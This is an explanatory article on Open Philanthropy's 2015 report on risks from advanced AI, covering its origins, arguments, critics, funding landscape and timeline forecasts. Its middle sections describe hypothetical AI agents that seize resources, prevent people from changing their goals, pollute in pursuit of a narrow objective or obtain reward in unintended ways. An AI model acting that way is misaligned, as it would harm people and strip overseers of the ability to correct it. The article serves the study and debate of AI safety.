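# Open Philanthropy's 2015 report on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence

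## What was the 2015 report and how did it come to be written?

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is a research report of August 2015 on whether a philanthropist should spend money to reduce the dangers of future AI. The report describes the risks as plausible and potentially very large, with few people working on them. It says the largest risks are probably at least a couple of decades away, but that the timing is very uncertain. By the time the report came out, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker based in San Francisco, had already reached several of its conclusions and acted on some of them. The organisation later became a large funder of AI safety work, which is the main reason people still read the report.

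### The organisation and its method

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities with good evidence that they help people cheaply. Karnofsky (2017) recounted in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that GiveWell opened a new arm in 2011, GiveWell Labs, that was free to consider any giving opportunity. GiveWell Labs worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. On 20 August 2014, Karnofsky (2014) announced in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that it had been renamed the Open Philanthropy Project. It was still part of GiveWell at the time of the report, in August 2015, and the report appears on both organisations' websites. The Open Philanthropy Project separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017, later dropped the word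 "Project", and became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives the growing number of outside donors as the chief reason for the new name.

GiveWell Labs staff first looked for the best individual projects, but found it very hard to judge a project without knowing its field and what other funders were supporting. By May 2013 they had turned to causes, or problem areas that a funder might support for several years, such as biosecurity. Open Philanthropy chooses among causes by three criteria, which it does not combine by formula. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially other large philanthropists; in 2014 and 2015 the staff mostly wrote about its opposite, "crowdedness". Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways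 to contribute to progress. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) keeps all three criteria but gives more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability than in the early years.

A shallow investigation is the first and quickest step in this process. The investigator reads some background material and talks to a few experts to find out what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who is already working on it. GiveWell (2013) planned to spend about 20 hours on each, compared with about three months for a deeper study. The purpose is to decide what to study next, so a shallow investigation is neither a recommendation to fund a cause nor original research. The copy of *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) on GiveWell's site opens with a notice that the staff had not vetted it to the standard of their charity recommendations.

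The AI report does not fit this template well. Open Philanthropy describes AI in the same notice as a topic its staff had "not previously examined", but in the background section it mentions several years of informal discussion and a significant amount of reading. The investigation began in January 2014, and the report came out 19 months later.

### From the 2012 criticism to the first interviews

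Karnofsky had known the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous since 2007, when he met people close to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell 2010), he granted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but did not think the Institute was a strong choice for donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it, and in 2012 he answered at length.

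In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky made three objections to the Institute's case. The Institute wanted someone to work out a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goal fits what humans want, before anyone built a machine far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the theory, because nobody could have tested it beforehand. He also thought the Institute's scenario was too specific. Specialised AI might change the world so much before such a machine was built that any theory written in 2012 would be useless.

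The remaining objection relied on a distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. An agent works out which action best serves its goal and then carries it out, whereas a tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. He expected advanced AI to take this safer form by default.

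Although Karnofsky was rejecting a charity, he called reducing extinction risks a relatively high-potential cause that he meant to investigate. His whole post depended on an inference about experts, which he explained in a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that such an important topic would have experts somewhere. Since hardly any computer scientists endorsed the Institute's views, he supposed that they had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to publish them. The tool–agent distinction was his best guess at what those counterarguments were.

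This assumption began to weaken in 2013, when Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risks, but were uninterested in MIRI's questions or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. In October of that year he discussed MIRI's strategy with two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, also took part, and both would become important to the report. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript of the conversation.

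After the investigation formally began, Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell, interviewed three well-known AI researchers. Steinhardt joined the first two interviews. One of the researchers was Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), Mitchell thought that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and that computer viruses and disputes over privacy were more serious. He thought researchers had little incentive to build a system that threatened society, but that it made sense to think about the question "at least a little bit".

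Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, took nearly the opposite view nine days later. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he said that the economic incentives to improve AI were immense and that the risks needed attention now. He thought his colleagues were silent because many associated the subject with science fiction or heard it as an attack on their field, most were busy with more immediate problems, and they lacked a technical framework for studying it. He suggested that a dozen researchers go on a retreat of a week or two to draft one. Like Karnofsky, Russell distinguished between agents and systems that were not agents, in his case "theorem-provers" that only evaluate propositions. He agreed that agents carried the greater risk but did not treat the distinction as a reason to wait.

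Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, whom Berger interviewed in April, saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. One of his reasons, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), was limited memory. A learning assistant he had worked on in the 2000s could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. He worried more about crime that used AI. Still, he would have been happy to see a foundation fund meetings on AI safety, and he thought research grants would probably draw academics to the subject.

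### The disagreement of June 2014

Three interviews were little evidence, and Berger and Karnofsky publicly drew different conclusions from them. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger set out which dangers to civilisation seemed most worth a philanthropist's money. He wrote that such dangers are important and receive little attention from other funders, but are hard to make progress on because people have little experience of preventing them. He worried more about human-made risks than natural ones, partly because humanity's long survival suggests that the natural risk is low. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. No such record exists for technologies that are decades old or still to come. Berger ranked biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberate cooling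 of the climate) second and AI third, though he was not confident that AI deserved its place.

He was inclined to defer to the majority of AI experts, who did not regard powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. But he remained interested because he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers to support their lack of concern. He thought funding one might be worthwhile even if it showed that they were right. He guessed that AI would get less money than the other contenders.

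Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that he found the cause more promising, "to a fairly substantial degree". He accepted that expert opinion was a reason to think there was little useful preparation to do yet. But he thought the stakes were large enough to justify work even if it had a relatively low probability of having any effect. This was compatible with his 2012 rejection of the argument that an infinitesimal chance of success would be enough, though he gave no figure for how low a probability he would accept. He wanted to see full-time, well-funded efforts with mainstream computer scientists involved. He said the investigation was meant to find out whether researchers were inactive out of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or whether theirs was a "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful", and he guessed it was the second.

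### *Superintelligence*, the conference and the letter

Two events in the following months settled the question for Karnofsky. One was the publication of *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue a badly chosen goal with disastrous results. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and found its message similar to MIRI's but more carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

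The book won much praise instead, some of it from public figures, and Russell agreed that getting machines' goals to match human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools and agents. His friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, who therefore could not already have had a refutation of them. In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky called the book's reception his most dramatic update on the matter. He had also been learning about deep learning and reinforcement learning, and the latter made agents look easier to build than he had supposed. Much of this evidence was second-hand, and different friends might have given him a different impression.

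In *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, published in October, Karnofsky (2014) still named biosecurity and geoengineering, rather than AI, as the top contenders among catastrophic risks. Howie Lempel, who was taking over this area of work, was studying AI in less depth. The staff then paused the AI investigation, apart from keeping up with major new writing, because they learned that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit, was about to hold a conference on the subject.

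Lempel and Steinhardt attended the conference in January 2015. Afterwards FLI published an open letter calling for "expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leaders of deep learning, as well as the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Mitchell, Russell, Dietterich and Steinhardt also signed.

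The letter was broad, and its signatories could have had self-driving cars or unemployment in mind, so Karnofsky did not take it as an endorsement of Bostrom. But he concluded from the letter and reports of the conference that his earlier guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments was wrong. His new explanation was that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks mixed technical and social questions that no branch of computer science had reason to study.

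The 2015 report went further. It argued that if the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they didn't, the report argued, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also worrying because the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so. This argument overlooks researchers who may have thought about loss of control, judged it remote, and signed because they supported the rest of the letter. The letter is better evidence for Karnofsky's narrower point, that senior researchers had no settled objection to work on AI risk.

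In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference a "major update" and AI a cause "highly important and worthy of investment". Its remaining doubt was how crowded the field was, because Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to research through FLI and the staff could not tell what gaps that would leave. The staff ranked biosecurity first. They saw it as the most threatening risk on their list, except possibly AI, and the one best suited to a full-time specialist. They placed AI in the next group, with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, as an area to watch for good grants.

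### The published report

All this was on record five months before the report appeared. Karnofsky (2015), in *Open Philanthropy Project*, admitted that the staff had put investigation ahead of writing and that their public pages lagged well behind their private work. The report, which Open Philanthropy's *Research Reports* dates to 11 August 2015, therefore mostly explains the reasons for a judgment Open Philanthropy had already made.

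The report opens with a one-page summary and a history of the investigation, then answers the three standard questions in turn. The first answer is the longest, with parts on timing, loss of control, military and political misuse, and what the writers were unsure of. The report ends with six questions for further research. The writers did not give their own estimate of the probability of catastrophe or propose a budget.

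Thirteen of the report's 33 listed sources are documents from FLI or MIRI. Open Philanthropy relied chiefly on an Edge.org discussion of Bostrom's book for the opposing view. It considered the discussion representative of the criticism and largely unconvincing, and had made what it called fairly extensive attempts to find better critics. It referred readers to a collection by Muehlhauser for replies to the critics. Muehlhauser had by then left MIRI to work for GiveWell, but he had not written the collection for GiveWell.

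Two scientific advisors did more to shape the text than anyone else outside the staff. Steinhardt, still a doctoral student, had written an essay on long-term AI risks that the writers quoted at length. Amodei, by then a research scientist at the Silicon Valley AI lab of the Chinese company Baidu, was the main source for the part on misuse and helped the writers judge the credentials of the people who signed FLI's letter. According to the footnotes, one or both advisors reviewed certain sections and approved particular paragraphs. Each of those paragraphs drew on conversations with the advisor who approved it, so the approval shows that the writers reported his opinion correctly but was not an independent check.

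Readers cannot check some of the evidence at all. Two of the report's central judgments were that nobody clearly knew how to build an advanced agent free of these dangers, and that machine learning had advanced much further in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring goals. In footnotes to both, GiveWell admitted that its reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" and rested on reading and many informal conversations. It cited Bostrom's book in support of the first judgment and Steinhardt's essay in support of the second. It described its comparisons between human intelligence and that of other species as "impressions" and said it had not documented the facts.

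## Why did the report judge the risks important, neglected and worth early work?

The report's longest published argument is that people could lose control of an advanced AI. Open Philanthropy took this argument largely from *Superintelligence* and called it "highly speculative", but thought it plausible enough to justify preparing.

### How a harmless goal could end in disaster

The argument begins with a machine that is far more capable than people and acts as an agent in Karnofsky's sense. Bostrom thought AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that one system gained a decisive lead. He also thought that a superintelligent machine could have almost any final goal, and that its makers would find it much easier to give it a trivial one, such as calculating the digits of pi, than to make it value human welfare.

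Almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and to stop others from interfering, because both make success more likely. People might interfere, and the agent could use the matter they are made of and depend on for something else. It could therefore destroy them without malice.

Open Philanthropy repeated two deliberately simple examples from Bostrom's book. In one, an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. In the other, an AI that manages a factory and aims to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Open Philanthropy thought neither scenario was likely, but used them to show how an agent with a seemingly limited goal could consume what people need to live.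 It also stressed that an AI might understand what its makers wanted and still pursue the goal they had actually programmed.

Stuart Russell gave a more technical reason to expect flawed goals to do harm, in a comment the report quoted. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values. Imagine an automated factory manager whose score depends on output and cost, but not on the state of the nearby river. If dumping another tonne of waste saves a cent, the manager will dump it, and will keep dumping for as long as that saves money. This happens only where the neglected variable trades off against the score, which is why Russell wrote "often". In his 2014 interview he had also doubted that training would solve the problem, because someone who teaches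 a machine by reward must still define what triggers the reward, and can get that wrong too.

Steinhardt also explained why values are harder to learn than facts. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which it can notice and correct. A system with the wrong goal gets no such signal, because its predictions may all come true while it does something terrible. Its trainers cannot simply supply the right answers either, since people are often mistaken about what they value and do not always act on it. Steinhardt considered this difference fundamental, not just a shortcoming of 2015 methods. His argument is more useful than most of this part of the report because it describes a mechanism that researchers can study. It gives a reason to think that bad goals could survive training, though not that they would be catastrophic.

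The writers also compared people with other animals. Because of human intelligence, the fate of many species now depends on what people decide, mostly through competition for resources. Evolution had relatively little time to improve on the intelligence of our hominid ancestors, so the improvement may have been small in absolute terms, but its effects were enormous. A machine only somewhat more intelligent than people might therefore have enormous effects too. However, the time a change took is a poor measure of its size, and animals did not design people or choose their goals, as people might do for machines.

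Engineers usually learn to make things safe by trial and error, and the writers feared that this would fail with advanced AI. A bridge has a few jobs and well-understood properties, such as the strength of its steel, while an AI agent might face an open-ended range of tasks, learn as it went and run much faster than its supervisors could think. Steinhardt saw the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading played a part, as an early sign of trouble. He worried that people might one day delegate government or the wider economy to systems they could no longer understand or correct.

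### Misuse by governments and others

Skill in programming, planning and persuasion would make a rogue agent dangerous, but it would also be valuable to a government or an army. The writers expected that states could use machine learning in the near term to sift the large amounts of data they collect through surveillance. They also expected cyberattacks to become more dangerous as people connected cars and other devices to the internet. Steinhardt thought that a small group with AI could carry out such an attack and be hard to detect beforehand. Governments would struggle to control AI the way they control nuclear material, because AI does not rely on any specific raw material.

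Amodei was most concerned about a more distant possibility, that an advanced system might improve a country's military strategy or even run its military operations. This would have different consequences from putting autonomous weapons on a battlefield. The writers thought that merely expecting a rival to make such an advance could upset relations between states, including nuclear deterrence. Amodei suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of AI, and among the hardest to reduce.

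The writers thought misuse could be as important as loss of control, and noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, had not focused on it. But they gave it much less space, and left the question of which risk was larger for later. The case for worrying about misuse needs fewer assumptions. It assumes a powerful tool and someone willing to abuse it, while the case for worrying about loss of control also assumes a machine that pursues a goal of its own.

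### Doubts, and the case for preparing anyway

Several of the writers' stated doubts concern that extra requirement. AI might remain narrow for a long time. For example, a system could read scientific papers and propose experiments without being able to plan strategically or influence people. Such systems might change the world so much that the risks looked different by the time general AI arrived. The first useful AI might also be tools rather than agents, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012. The writers thought it possible, though unlikely, that intelligence beyond the human level would bring little extra power.

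They were also unsure how fast AI would progress from below human level to above it. Chess programs, for example, took decades to go from rivalling the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. They also thought a machine with a flawed goal might satisfy it harmlessly by setting its own reward signal to the maximum. But on a page of his book that they cited, Bostrom used such a machine as an example of an agent that turns everything within reach into infrastructure for its goal.

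Open Philanthropy concluded that "extreme uncertainty", combined with plausibility and extremely large stakes, favoured preparing. Uncertainty alone could not justify preparing, because people are uncertain about countless imaginary disasters. Critics have made this complaint about *Superintelligence* and similar warnings. The essay *Apocalyptomania*, on Don Howard's blog, argues that anyone who assigns infinite harm to an imagined catastrophe will find it outweighs every benefit, however improbable the catastrophe.

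The report did not assume infinite harm or propose stopping AI research. But very large finite stakes cause a similar difficulty, because a programme can look like an excellent bargain even when nobody can tell whether it helps. Suppose a $10 million programme reduces the chance of seven billion deaths by one in a million. On average it saves 7,000 lives, at about $1,400 each. Nobody could distinguish that reduction from no effect, or from a slight increase in the danger.

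So the inference needs evidence that the catastrophe is more than barely possible, and some reason to think that early work would make it less likely. For the probability, the report offers Steinhardt's argument about values and its own comparison with other species. These are stronger grounds than "we cannot rule it out", but the report never uses them to give even a rough figure.

Open Philanthropy had also looked into whether a funder might make things worse. In May 2015 it interviewed Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. According to its *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), he thought that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared, but was highly uncertain whether it would raise the risk of extinction overall. He expected a funder concerned with safety to reduce the risks from AI, even if some of its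 grants sped up the technology, because the funder might draw the field towards safety. There was almost no evidence against which to check his judgment.

### The critics in "The Myth of AI"

The Edge.org discussion that the report used for the opposing view opened with a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) praised the techniques of AI research but objected to the "mythology" that engineers are creating a superior new form of life. He compared this belief to a religion in which people serve a deity and its priests collect the benefits. He argued that companies present automatic translation as the work of a freestanding machine and so avoid paying the millions of human translators whose work it draws on every day. He also argued that people trust recommendation systems although nobody can tell how far these measure tastes and how far they shape them.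 Testing this properly would require a population that had never seen the recommendations.

Lanier then imagined that someone had found a cheap way to print small killer drones. He thought it would hardly matter whether terrorists, bored teenagers or an AI sent them out, because the danger would come from the drones, and society would have to find a way to stop people from using them. He considered fear of autonomous algorithms a distraction from this political problem, especially since no algorithm was yet good enough to run such an attack.

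Other participants were more interested in whether machines would want to harm anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more practical case, also published on his blog, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. AI researchers had told him that computing power and data were often growing exponentially, but they had no evidence that intelligence was. He therefore expected people to have decades to reprogram any system whose decisions they disliked, and he saw no clear advantage to an AI in making itself unalterable. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who also took part, had just argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that malevolent AI was probably centuries away.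 He pointed out that the robot vacuum cleaner made by his previous company, iRobot, did not know that humans exist.

Russell replied on Edge that many of the participants were answering bad arguments, such as crude extrapolations from the growth of computing power or stories about machines that become conscious and turn evil. He thought they ignored the better argument, that a machine might competently pursue a badly specified objective. Open Philanthropy adopted this reply, which works well against Pinker's comment. It also suggests an answer to Lanier, because Russell imagined a system connected through the internet to billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure, which would not need drones of its own. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) directly answered Kelly's question about unalterable programs. An agent is more likely to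 achieve its present goal if nobody can replace that goal with another.

Kelly's point about time is harder to dismiss. Pinker made it too, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he did discuss a machine that pursues one goal at the expense of human safety. He wrote that this fear assumes AI "will descend upon us faster than we can design fail-safe precautions". He thought progress was very slow, so he expected engineers to have plenty of chances to learn from each small step. Open Philanthropy had reasons to doubt this, but it had also listed the speed of progress among the things it did not know. Its verdict that the critics were largely unconvincing is much better justified for the remark about alpha males than for this argument.

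### How little money the field had

Open Philanthropy found very few organisations working on these risks in 2015. MIRI had raised $1,237,557 in 2014, slightly less than the year before, when it had received an unusual gift of about $525,000. The Future of Humanity Institute had a 2013 budget of about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) and spent only part of it on AI. Open Philanthropy had no figures for three newer bodies: FLI, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. It also said that very little of the existing work came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning.

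Elon Musk's $10 million gift to FLI was more than four times the combined annual income of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), $1.5 million of it was for a research centre led by Bostrom, so not all of the money went to newcomers. FLI's call for proposals drew about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, so there was still room for further donations.

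Open Philanthropy took this response as a sign that researchers wanted to do the work. The response shows that Musk's money could not have paid for every proposal, but it is weaker evidence of how many good projects went unfunded. FLI had invited proposals on topics as varied as the ethics of self-driving cars, labour-market forecasts and summer schools, and academics who need grants can often describe their existing interests in a funder's terms.

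### Whether early work could help

FLI's list of topics was too broad to show what a safety researcher should do. Its computer science part asked how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to make sure that the specification itself rules out unwanted behaviour, how to keep intruders out and how to let people retain control once a system is running. Amodei and Steinhardt proposed five more specific directions for research:

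- Teach machines values instead of programming goals by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, an algorithm watches someone act and infers what that person is trying to achieve.
- Improve calibration, so that a system can tell a reliable prediction from one based on confusing data that might be badly wrong.
- Make the decisions of machine learning systems easier for people to understand.
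- Make systems perform reliably when their circumstances change.
- Design better user interfaces.

The writers thought that sustained progress on these problems could reduce the risk of unintended consequences, including loss of control, but their evidence was mainly that this seemed plausible to them and to the two advisors. Steinhardt acknowledged that learning values by observation is difficult, because people often act immorally and a machine that copied their apparent values would copy their faults. Ten months after the report, the advisors, Amodei and Steinhardt, made the agenda more precise with colleagues in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper described five practical problems, including how to stop a system from causing side effects that its objective does not mention and from obtaining reward in unintended ways. Reliability in changed circumstances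 remained on the list under the name "distributional shift".

Open Philanthropy expected the largest risks to be at least a couple of decades away, and acknowledged that people working closer to that time might do the important work better, making earlier efforts redundant. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) later gave a related reason for calm in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. He granted that AI poses problems nobody can yet solve, but distinguished those that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they cannot. The worry about redundancy is strongest for the first kind. But the expectation of a solution usually depends on someone working on the problem, and in 2015 few people were.

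Open Philanthropy gave several reasons to start work early. Advanced AI might arrive sooner than it expected. A mature research community takes years to build and might need to exist well before advanced AI does, and an early funder could influence its direction for decades. Brundage likewise thought research was worthwhile now even if advanced AI was decades off. Open Philanthropy also expected much of the work to help with nearer-term problems, such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment.

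That last reason has a drawback, because companies and governments have their own incentives to pay for research that solves present problems. Better user interfaces or more reliable predictions, for example, are worth money to a business. A philanthropist adds most where a problem matters later but needs work now. Open Philanthropy's staff were looking for such problems in the weeks around the report's publication. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015) and *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) record that staff asked both men whether any computer security research was unimportant in the near term, and so attracted little investment, but might take decades and become vital once AI was more advanced.

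Open Philanthropy thought it would be premature to advocate new rules, because nobody yet understood the risks or the policy options well enough. It recognised that a funder might provoke such rules by drawing attention to the dangers, but guessed that the opposite was more likely. Governments might regulate AI whatever philanthropists did, and careful study of policy could make the result more sensible. Technical research seemed especially safe to fund, because the public might see less need for regulation if computer scientists appeared to be taking the risks seriously. Open Philanthropy counted this as an advantage, but reassuring the public could also delay rules that turned out to be necessary.

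## When did the report expect advanced AI, and how do those dates look in 2026?

The case for starting early depended partly on how soon advanced AI might arrive, which the 2015 report left vague. Open Philanthropy thought it plausible that "some time this century" people would build systems able to do many or even all human cognitive tasks. It expected the largest risks to be at least a couple of decades away. It gave no probability of its own for any date and relied on surveys of researchers for figures. It wrote that many researchers saw a substantial probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 10 to 40 years, and that many saw a 10% chance within 10 years. HLMI means AI that can match or outdo a typical human in most human professions.

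The writers had not vetted these judgments and did not know how much weight to put on the details. They still took the 10% figure as a sign that very powerful AI might exist relatively soon. That is compatible with expecting the largest risks later, since a 10% chance of HLMI in the first ten years leaves a 90% chance that it arrives later or never.

### The survey behind the figures

The figures came from a survey that Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that they invited about 550 people from four groups. The first group had taken part in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and were mostly theorists and often sceptical of grand claims. The second had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the AGI researchers among them were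 committed to building machines with broad, human-like abilities. The third were members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the fourth were the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". They then asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI exists. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". The table gives the median answers.

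| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median for an even chance was 2040, largely because 42% of the replies came from the AGI conferences. In the other three groups the median was 2048 or later. The averages were later still, at 2081 for all respondents, because a few people named very distant years. Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" from these calculations, although 28 people had chosen it for the 90% mark. Counting those answers as later than any date would have made the 90% median later.

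They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of HLMI. The median respondent said 10% and 75%. The most-cited authors gave lower estimates of 5% and 50%.

People who thought the subject misguided may have been less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for an answer, and three replied. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues did, but three replies are too few to show whether the sample was biased. Müller and Bostrom also admitted that "most human professions" was ambiguous, since it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. They said they aimed to gauge opinion, not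 to produce well-founded predictions.

### What Open Philanthropy made of the evidence

Two months after the report, Muehlhauser (2015) answered the title question of *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* with "Very little". He singled out the replies of the most-cited authors, because most other surveys had polled HLMI enthusiasts, people who were not AI scientists, or people who had not been chosen by an objective rule. He still thought expert judgments as a whole were somewhat informative, because experts could have widely agreed that HLMI was at least a century away but had not.

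But he suspected that forecasters with no idea of the answer tend to say 10 to 50 years, because 10 years seems the earliest reasonable guess when nobody can see a path to the technology, and anything beyond 50 seems overconfident. Judging by eye from a chart of past predictions, he thought the median predicted date had moved about one year later with each passing year, as it would if people were guessing this way.

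The main alternative was to estimate how much computation the human brain performs and when computers would match it at a reasonable price. Muehlhauser gave this little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the harder part. The resulting dates agreed with the surveys, but the experts surveyed may have had well-known hardware forecasts in mind when they answered.

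Muehlhauser's own 70% interval for the arrival of HLMI was 10 to 120 years. In a footnote to the original version, Muehlhauser (2015) called the interval unstable and said that on another day he might have answered 15 to 90 years or 10 to 150. Elsewhere in the review he confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within 10 years. That prediction fits poorly with a 15% chance of HLMI within the decade, which his interval would imply if he divided the remaining 30% evenly, but he may not have meant an even division. Still, Open Philanthropy's own analyst was apparently more doubtful about early HLMI than the researchers whose 10% estimate the report had cited.

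### Transformative AI and the 10% estimate

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy adopted a milestone based on AI's effects on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition. AI would count as transformative if it met any one of three criteria:

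- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

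This is mostly a lower bar than HLMI, since a system that could do little besides scientific research might still qualify if it sped up science enough.

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years (by May 2036) at 10% or more. He called this view "moderately robust", meaning he was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also produce an estimate of at least 10%. He was highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%. In a companion post, Open Philanthropy said that transformative AI was also "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

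He gave the surveys little weight because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Some might be too optimistic because they were enthusiasts, and others too pessimistic because they had not allowed for the rapid growth in the field's funding and workforce. He relied more on recent progress in deep learning, in which large neural networks learn patterns from data. On a standard image recognition test, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Speech recognition had improved similarly, and in March 2016 the program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one.

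Karnofsky was interested that one fairly simple approach had succeeded at such different tasks. Progress might be fast and broad if a few general methods can produce most human abilities, but researchers have a very long way to go if each ability needs its own specialised algorithm. He thought neither neuroscience nor AI research could yet rule out either possibility, and that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

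To find out how many obstacles remained, Amodei, Steinhardt and another young researcher, Chris Olah, listed "core open problems", important kinds of reasoning that machines could not yet reproduce. Three more early-career researchers later joined them. Karnofsky concluded from their discussions that the list was not clearly very long and that several problems might share a solution. None clearly required decades of trial and error or further study of the human brain. Taken together, the researchers' own estimates also pointed to a probability of at least 10%.

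This was the weakest part of the argument for anyone outside the organisation, because Karnofsky could not share the list. The three main advisors were also his friends and, as he acknowledged, not a representative sample. He said that a longer and more varied list, or lower estimates from the advisors, could have led him to a much lower figure. He also did not give 10% to every exciting technology. For example, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

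Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared working to stop AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars, and said that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought this could be true of certain kinds of AI, but he had found no systematic argument for it, and the survey suggested that many experts disagreed. Ng was also talking about AI that turns evil, which is a narrower idea than AI that transforms the economy, so his remark is weaker evidence against the 10% estimate than it first appears.

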